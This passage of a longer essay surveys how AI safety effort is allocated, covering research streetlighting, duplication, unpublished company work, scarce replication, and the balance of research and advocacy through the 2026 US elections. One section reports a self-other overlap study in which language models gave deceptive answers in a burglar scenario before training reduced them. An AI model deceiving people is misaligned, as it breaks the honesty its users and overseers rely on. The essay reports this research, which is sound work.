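Selection doesn't explain why newcomers start on easy problems, so Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A researcher glimpses the hard part of a problem, sees no way to begin and turns to something easier almost without noticing. She then justifies the switch, for instance by saying that her work will improve current systems, which can then help solve the rest of the problem. Arguing against this justification won't work, because she will find another.

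Wentworth blames recruitment for much of this. He says university effective altruism clubs mainly bring in typical science undergraduates, who lack the technical background to make progress on the hardest problems. He would recruit people at about the level of a physics PhD and keep them in a mostly separate community so that they don't absorb the existing field's habits.

The autoencoder episode partly fits this account. Reconstruction error was easy to improve, and researchers improved it for more than a year before many asked whether the improvements helped. But Google DeepMind's team also set up a test that its own method could fail, and changed course when the method failed. Wentworth's model doesn't obviously allow for Bob to do the same.

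A reviewer of the post argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible attention to tractability. The reviewer also said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants, and that most work in any field is poor. Another commenter compared Wentworth's position to that of language researchers who insisted for years that neural networks were learning only the surface of language, while the networks kept getting better.

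Perhaps the hardest reply for Wentworth to answer is that theorists who tackle the hardest problems directly have few ways to find out whether they are getting closer. Alice's lack of progress could mean that the problem needs a stronger researcher, or that nobody can solve it yet. Bob can at least discover that he is wrong about something. Wentworth admits that his selection model doesn't show that easy problems are the wrong ones to work on, and he leaves that argument to other posts by himself and Soares.

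A more sympathetic reviewer found the description of streetlighting and the criticism of recruitment insightful, but thought that researchers with good taste can do valuable work by following their curiosity, even if they don't aim at the central problem. Funders can test the recruitment idea more easily than the psychological claims. Coefficient Giving's grant to Jacob Tsimerman, who is trying to bring leading mathematicians into the field, comes close to what Wentworth proposed.

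### AE Studio's search for overlooked ideas

The software consultancy AE Studio has deliberately tried to work on neglected approaches. It had been using its profits to develop brain-computer interfaces, and in December 2023 it announced in *The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach* that it would put more effort into AI alignment. It asked people in the field for suggestions and said it would favour neglected agendas that seemed creative, promising and plausible.

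Its best-known result is a method called self-other overlap, inspired by research on empathy. Carauleanu and colleagues trained language models so that their internal activity on statements about themselves became more like their activity on statements about others. They gave each model a scenario in which a burglar asks which room contains something valuable. The share of deceptive answers fell from 73.6 to 17.2 percent in a small model, and from 100 percent to 9.3 and 2.7 percent in two larger ones.

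This is a large change on a simple test, and most people wouldn't consider the lie in question, told to a burglar, to be misconduct. The result doesn't show that the method would stop a capable model from deceiving people for its own reasons. Still, the work gave other researchers a concrete idea to examine that the main agendas might not have produced.

AE Studio's choices also reflect its own skills. A company with a background in neuroscience will notice overlooked ideas about brains more readily than ones about, say, cryptography, so several such programmes with different backgrounds would search more widely. To judge the strategy, outsiders would need to know how many ideas the company tried and dropped, as well as which ones led to papers.

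### Documented duplication

Evidence that AI safety researchers repeat each other's work comes mostly from individual cases. The two autoencoder papers of 2023 used similar methods and appeared at about the same time, as did the two probing studies of 2025. In both pairs, the second study used different models or tasks and made the first more believable. Duplication among the groups compiling computer-chip prices is more likely to be wasteful.

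Some duplication never appears in print. One newcomer to AI governance described abandoning a project after another team published a very similar paper. The newcomer had done only preparatory work and didn't think continuing would add anything distinct. The newcomer lost some time, but the field avoided a redundant paper. Finding out earlier would have been better, but people working without a mentor or colleagues are the least likely to hear what others are doing.

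A researcher hiring for governance jobs replied that similar work released at the same time would hardly count against an applicant. Separate teams often notice different things, so their combined result can be better than either team's work alone. The researcher also relayed, without fully endorsing it, the view that people almost never get completely scooped, because two projects usually differ in some way that matters. The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's research acted accordingly, adding new material to their own papers when they learned of a rival's.

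This reply works best for open-ended questions. Two analyses of how to enforce an AI treaty will probably differ in useful ways, while two literature reviews of the same 40 papers may not. It also doesn't settle whether the second team could have done something more useful.

Testing also overlaps, because companies, government institutes and nonprofits often examine the same model. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models. This repetition is useful because a company has a stake in its own results. But a second tester who uses the same questions and prompts the model in the same way will tend to miss whatever the first one missed. Testers can reduce this waste by sharing their methods and then deliberately using different ones.

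### Research that companies keep to themselves

Outsiders can't avoid repeating work they don't know about. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former staff of three leading companies, and these accounts vary a good deal.

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. He was mostly referring to work on practical problems such as abuse and self-harm. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company published most of its work relevant to existential risk, but added that he might be better than most at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, had met resistance to publishing research that drew attention to such risks.

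Google DeepMind reportedly introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. At Anthropic, two researchers said staff were largely free to publish but had to weigh the benefits against the effort. Outsiders will therefore not see all the research even at the company with the most permissive policy in these accounts.

Much of this has an innocent explanation, such as the time it takes to write a paper or the risk of helping attackers. Many improvements are too small or too specific for a journal to publish. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A safer model may attract customers, and a company that publishes a technique it finds too expensive to use invites criticism for not using it.

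Secrecy can cause neglect as well as duplication. An outside researcher may leave an obvious problem alone because they wrongly assume that companies are already working on it, and then nobody does. Researchers may also spend a year rediscovering something a company already knows because they assumed no company had studied it. Such duplication is nearly impossible to document, because only the people keeping the original work private could recognise it.

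In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new abilities. The published terms don't appear to cover ways of dealing with those problems, where companies are most likely to be duplicating each other's research. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests short research notes as a partial solution, since they take much less time than papers. Even a list of the topics a company is working on, without results, would help outsiders choose what to work on.

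One possible benefit of private duplication is that a company that has to work out its own safety techniques will have staff who know how to apply them. If companies could copy each other's techniques, some might not bother to employ people who understand them. But a company that works out its own methods will also make mistakes that another company could have warned it about.

### Too little deliberate repetition

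Accidental repetition would matter less if it produced reliable checks, and deliberate checks seem scarce. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations.

The sample is only ten papers, and one person classified them all. If one paper in five met Navaie's standard, a random sample of ten would still contain none about 11 percent of the time. A more basic problem is that a paper reporting a new result can hardly cite a replication of it, because nobody has had time to do one. *Emergent Misalignment* would have failed the test on the day it appeared, even though several teams later reproduced its main finding. Counting later papers that repeat an earlier result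 would be a fairer measure.

The incentives still suggest a shortage of replications. Credit goes mainly to new findings, as Romero argued about science in general, and a junior researcher who needs a distinctive paper to get a job has little reason to check someone else's. Researchers replicated the emergent misalignment results because that was the first step towards new work. A result that suggests no obvious follow-up work may never be replicated, even if companies or governments rely on it.

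Replication can also be harder than it sounds. Researchers who study fuzzing, a way of finding software bugs by feeding a program random inputs, discovered that many published results depended on details such as the random starting point and how people counted the bugs. Copying every detail would give the same numbers and teach little. A useful replication changes the details that shouldn't matter and tests whether the result still holds.

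Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to replicating AI safety research. When one researcher proposed an organisation to replicate important papers, one commenter offered to give probably at least $100,000 in the first year, and another offered at least $50,000. Someone who helps to run the Survival and Flourishing Fund was confident that such a group could easily raise money there. The researcher planned to start with a pilot costing about $50,000, a third of what the two commenters had offered. The researcher still had to find people who would rather spend a year checking other people's results than publishing their own.

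## The division of effort between research, policy work and advocacy

Safety research prevents harm only if someone uses the results. Some critics therefore think the field's worst misallocation is that it pays too many people to study the problem and too few to persuade governments and companies to act.

### From a finding to a law

Suppose a technical researcher devises a test of whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. A policy researcher might then study which companies should have to run the test and what should happen if a model fails. Legislative drafters turn the recommendation into a bill with definitions, deadlines and penalties. Advocates try to get the bill passed. Some meet officials and their staff, while others address the public through books, videos, protests or election campaigns.

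Counting how many people work in research, policy and advocacy is hard because one person may do several of these jobs. A think-tank researcher, for example, may spend an afternoon on advocacy, briefing a senator's staff.

### Two estimates from 2025

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commissioned Michael Dickens to look for neglected projects in AI safety and governance. According to its summary, his review covered 34 areas of interest and 77 organisations. Rethink Priorities put funding for implementation, the work of getting safety ideas adopted, at less than 10 percent of funding for research.

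The review gives this figure little support. Dickens examined only two areas, advocacy about extinction risk and ways to make advanced AI go well for animals. He wrote that he had not seriously tried to measure how much effort went to research and how much to policy and advocacy. An AI research tool estimated for him that research had roughly twice as much staff and money. He thought the real imbalance was larger, because the tool had missed many independent researchers and counted policy research as policy work.

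Jason Green-Lowe (2025), in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, estimated that the field had three governance researchers for every governance advocate. He ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for safety laws. He went through the websites of American organisations, with some help from LinkedIn, and sorted people by job title. He counted a "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "government relations associate" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups, and left out technical researchers, government employees and most professors.

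He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates. The ratio changes somewhat with different rules:

| Rule | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Adding his own ten staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Allowing for advocacy that researchers do part-time | about 180 | about 65 | 2.8 |
| Adding Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |

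The result depends more on whether job titles describe what people do than on these choices, which make little difference. Outsiders can't easily check the titles because Green-Lowe kept his list of names private. He also had a stake in the answer, since most of the field's large donors had declined to fund his organisation.

Rethink Priorities compared money for implementation with money for all research, including technical research, while Green-Lowe compared numbers of people, and only within American governance. If we add his 202.5 researchers to the roughly 600 people who worked on technical safety in 2025, the number of advocates he counted is 7 percent of the number of researchers. That fits the summary's figure, but the technical count is worldwide and the advocates are all American, so the true percentage must be higher.

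### Why the ratio might be wrong

Green-Lowe compares policy research to surveying a building site. One surveyor can make a thousand carpenters more productive, but five surveyors are little use to one carpenter. Likewise, a better policy proposal helps only to the extent that someone presents it to people who can act on it.

The loss from the present ratio depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose the good done is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers multiplied by the square root of the number of advocates. The best split is then even, and the split in Green-Lowe's numbers does about 18 percent less good. If returns to advocacy don't diminish, the best split is two advocates for each researcher, and the present split does half as much good as it could. But if a 1 percent increase in research does 3.6 times as much good as a 1 percent increase in advocacy, the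 present split is the best one.

Research also lasts. An advocate can use a proposal written three years ago in another country, so a field that already has plenty of proposals can move people into advocacy for a while without running short. Green-Lowe accepts that a field should have many more ideas than bills, but objects to spending five or ten times as long proposing ideas as drafting bills, because drafting is the harder job.

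He says that in December 2024 at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. The following April, a staffer at another office asked him for something explaining what a data centre is. These are one lobbyist's recollections, but another research paper would have done little to help these offices.

This argument applies less well to technical research, because companies can adopt a safety technique without any law. A reader of Green-Lowe's *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025) pointed out that many people see solving alignment cheaply as a better bet than out-lobbying an industry that raises hundreds of billions of dollars. The reader didn't find this conclusive and wanted the field to fund both. Green-Lowe replied that he had no complaint about technical research and expected companies to adopt most of its good ideas.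 He argues for moving governance researchers into advocacy. Dickens goes further and prefers policy to technical work, partly because he thinks researchers are nowhere close to solving alignment.

Both also appeal to urgency. Dickens put the chance of AI that radically transforms society within five years at 25 to 75 percent, and thought most safety work would take two decades or more to produce benefits. An academic field can take ten or twenty years to agree on how to govern a technology, and by then the decision may no longer matter.

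But legislation is slow too. Green-Lowe estimated that even a bill with massive support in May 2025 would not have produced working regulations until about October 2027. If advocates first needed three years to build that support, the date would be around 2030. Someone who expects the decisive moment in 2028 should therefore doubt the value of a new lobbying group as well as a new research institute, and might prefer work that companies can use immediately. The argument from urgency is strongest for people who expect that moment in roughly four to ten years.

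### Whether advocacy backfires

Advocates can turn people against their own cause. One reader of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* argued that this had already happened. Safety advocates took modest, technical proposals to the Biden administration, which began to put some of them into effect. Republicans, who had been fairly neutral, then opposed AI safety policy because Biden had supported it.

Green-Lowe thought the opposition was weaker than this suggests. Republican staff he met in 2025 weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks but were waiting to see what position the Trump administration would take. He blamed the advocates for relying on an executive order, which needs no votes from the other party, and recommended endorsing only bills with sponsors from both parties.

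Dickens looked at research on protests, which many people expect to backfire. He found that peaceful protests tend to increase public support, although the evidence could be stronger, and that violent ones may reduce it. He inferred that milder forms of advocacy were unlikely to do harm, though he admitted he had no direct evidence. The inference is doubtful, because quiet meetings with officials are among the mildest forms of advocacy, and they led to the executive order that the reader blamed.

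He did think that warnings about AI becoming enormously powerful had backfired badly, because they encouraged some people to build it first. He advises stressing that AI is dangerous whoever builds it, rather than stressing its importance.

A failed bill might also make later ones harder to pass. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the legislature had passed. The policy writer Anton Leicht worried that politicians elsewhere would think the case for such laws was weak. California has since enacted another AI safety law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, so the veto didn't prevent further legislation there, though it may have had more effect in states that never tried to pass such a law.

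### Whether anyone knows what to ask for

Advocating for a bad law could be worse than not advocating at all. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, of what is now Coefficient Giving, saw no consensus even on whether it would be good or bad for AI to arrive sooner. By 2023 he tentatively supported some policies. A funder this uncertain has good reason to pay for research before advocacy.

Green-Lowe answers that some measures, such as outside audits and whistleblower protection, would help under almost any view of AI. He estimates that his own organisation's proposals would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. If the proposals gave even a 0.1 percent chance of preventing a billion deaths, and each life were worth $1 million, the expected benefit would be $1 trillion.

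The calculation is correct, but the 0.1 percent is an assumption, and that assumption is what is in dispute. A sceptic might say that an audit requirement would do nothing to prevent a disaster of that size, or would make one more likely by giving companies an official certificate to point to. Research on whether audits find dangerous behaviour would help settle this.

Dickens adds that legislators can replace a weak law with a stronger one. After a brief look at history, he thought weak regulation led to strong regulation more often than not, though he also found cases where it did not. Uncertainty about details is therefore a poor reason to wait, particularly for measures that are easy to amend. It is a better reason to be careful with a treaty or a new agency, which is hard to change once established.

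### What charities can pay for

Legal limits could explain some of the imbalance even if donors agreed with Green-Lowe. American charities can spend only a limited amount on lobbying and cannot campaign for candidates. Private foundations face tax penalties if they earmark grants for lobbying. A foundation can easily pay for a paper on AI audits, but not for a campaign to pass a particular bill on them.

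These rules still let charities explain AI to officials and publish policy analysis. Individual donors who give up the tax deduction can also support groups that lobby freely. The Center for AI Safety, for example, has a separate Action Fund for political work.

Institutions may be more cautious than the law requires. Manifund reports that the Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing managers attributed its closure partly to friction over certain grants, including some close to policy. The company that helps run the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds has said it doesn't want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. That aim is reasonable, but it will exclude advocacy work far more often than mathematical research.

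Dickens thinks small donors have an advantage in funding protests. Opponents can dismiss protesters as hired if a billionaire's foundation pays for the protest, but not if the money comes from a few hundred individual donations.

### Judging advocates by results

Advocacy is harder for funders to evaluate than research. A funder can read a research paper, but advocates often work in private, and many other people influence the same decision. *Lobbying and Policy Change*, a 2009 book on American lobbying that Dickens cites, found that most factors didn't predict who would succeed. One of the better predictors was how many former government officials a side employed.

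Chance also plays a large part. Green-Lowe gives the example of a proposed law on patients' rights that Congress was seriously considering in summer 2001. After the attacks of 11 September, Congress turned to national security and dropped it, though the groups behind the proposal were no less competent than before.

Funders who want visible results may therefore choose research, for much the same reason that Wentworth thinks researchers choose easy problems. A commenter on Dickens's review, who sits on an OECD working group on AI, wrote that large companies employ people solely to attend the committees that write technical standards. The commenter said that safety researchers attend when they can, alongside teaching and fundraising, and struggle to find funders for such unglamorous work.

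It is no easier to show that a governance paper has reduced risk than to show that advocacy has, since a paper can have an effect only if an advocate succeeds. Funders could judge advocates by intermediate results, such as whether a legislator adopts their wording or asks their question at a hearing. These results don't prove that the world is safer, but they are closer to that goal than a paper's download count.

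### Donors and elections in 2026

Large donors have shown more interest in policy since the two estimates were made. Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Macroscopic's only named AI programme is on governance, and Astralis supports the European team of the Institute for Law & AI. However, Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which supported both policy and research organisations in 2025, according to Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

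Published totals don't show how much of this money reaches advocates. Coefficient Giving expects to commit $1 billion in 2026 to technical safety, security and field-building, and gives no separate figure for policy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its $63 million by group of evaluators rather than by kind of work. Jaan Tallinn's stated priorities for the fund include liability laws, speed limits on AI development and mandatory off-switches. Most of these would need legislation, but the list doesn't show how much money went to people trying to pass it.

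The clearest change was in elections. In February 2026 Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First, a group that supports candidates who favour stricter oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Its main opponent was Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Meta separately planned to spend $65 million on state contests. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results for Congress:

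| Group | Aim | Spending | Candidates who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Stricter regulation | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future | Light national regulation | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

The number of winning candidates a group backed is a poor measure of its influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, and it planned advertisements that need not mention AI, on subjects such as the economy and immigration. It also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

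The most expensive case was a New York primary in June, which gave both sides reason to regret some of their spending. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Bores lost, but the attack on him mobilised safety advocates, and OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation.

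The risk of partisanship also remains. Public First supported candidates from both parties, but several of the Republicans it backed lost and its Democrats did better, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Little of this money would otherwise have paid for research. Before the election, Public First's fundraising arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Pro-regulation politics therefore depends heavily on one AI company, which is unlikely to fund a campaign to stop companies like itself from building more powerful systems. Advocates who want such a ban, as Dickens does, may still be short of money.

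### Laws passed, and the estimates today

California, Colorado and New York now have substantial AI laws, and the legislators who wrote the first two will sit in the next Congress. This shows that legislators can act, but not that outside advocates caused them to. Dickens listed AI safety bills from the United States, Britain and the European Union and found that legislators had apparently written most of them without help from nonprofits. If so, there may be less need for outside drafters than he and Green-Lowe believe.

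The state laws are also vulnerable. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm has urged Congress to adopt a White House plan that would override them, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s Dark Money*. A new federal safety law would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, so blocking one is much easier than passing one.

Public opinion is less of an obstacle. In an exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Much of their concern was about electricity bills, data centres and jobs. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) notes that voters don't yet rank AI among their most important issues. An extra dollar would therefore probably do more good if spent on turning existing concern into specific legislation than on raising general alarm.

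Nobody appears to have repeated either of the 2025 estimates. The figure of less than 10 percent was already weak, and it is unreliable for 2026 if implementation includes election spending. If half of the $1.85 billion that philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026 goes to research, Public First's spending alone would equal about 7 percent of research spending. Spending by ordinary advocacy groups could bring the total above 10 percent. But Rethink Priorities used "implementation" mostly to mean drafting bills and briefing officials, rather than running television advertisements.

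Green-Lowe's three-to-one ratio may still be roughly right for staff, because an election campaign can spend $63 million without employing many permanent advocates. The 56 advocates he counted would cost about $11 million a year at $200,000 each. His organisation has since mostly shut down, and he now helps fellows with their research, according to his MATS staff profile, *Jason Green-Lowe*.
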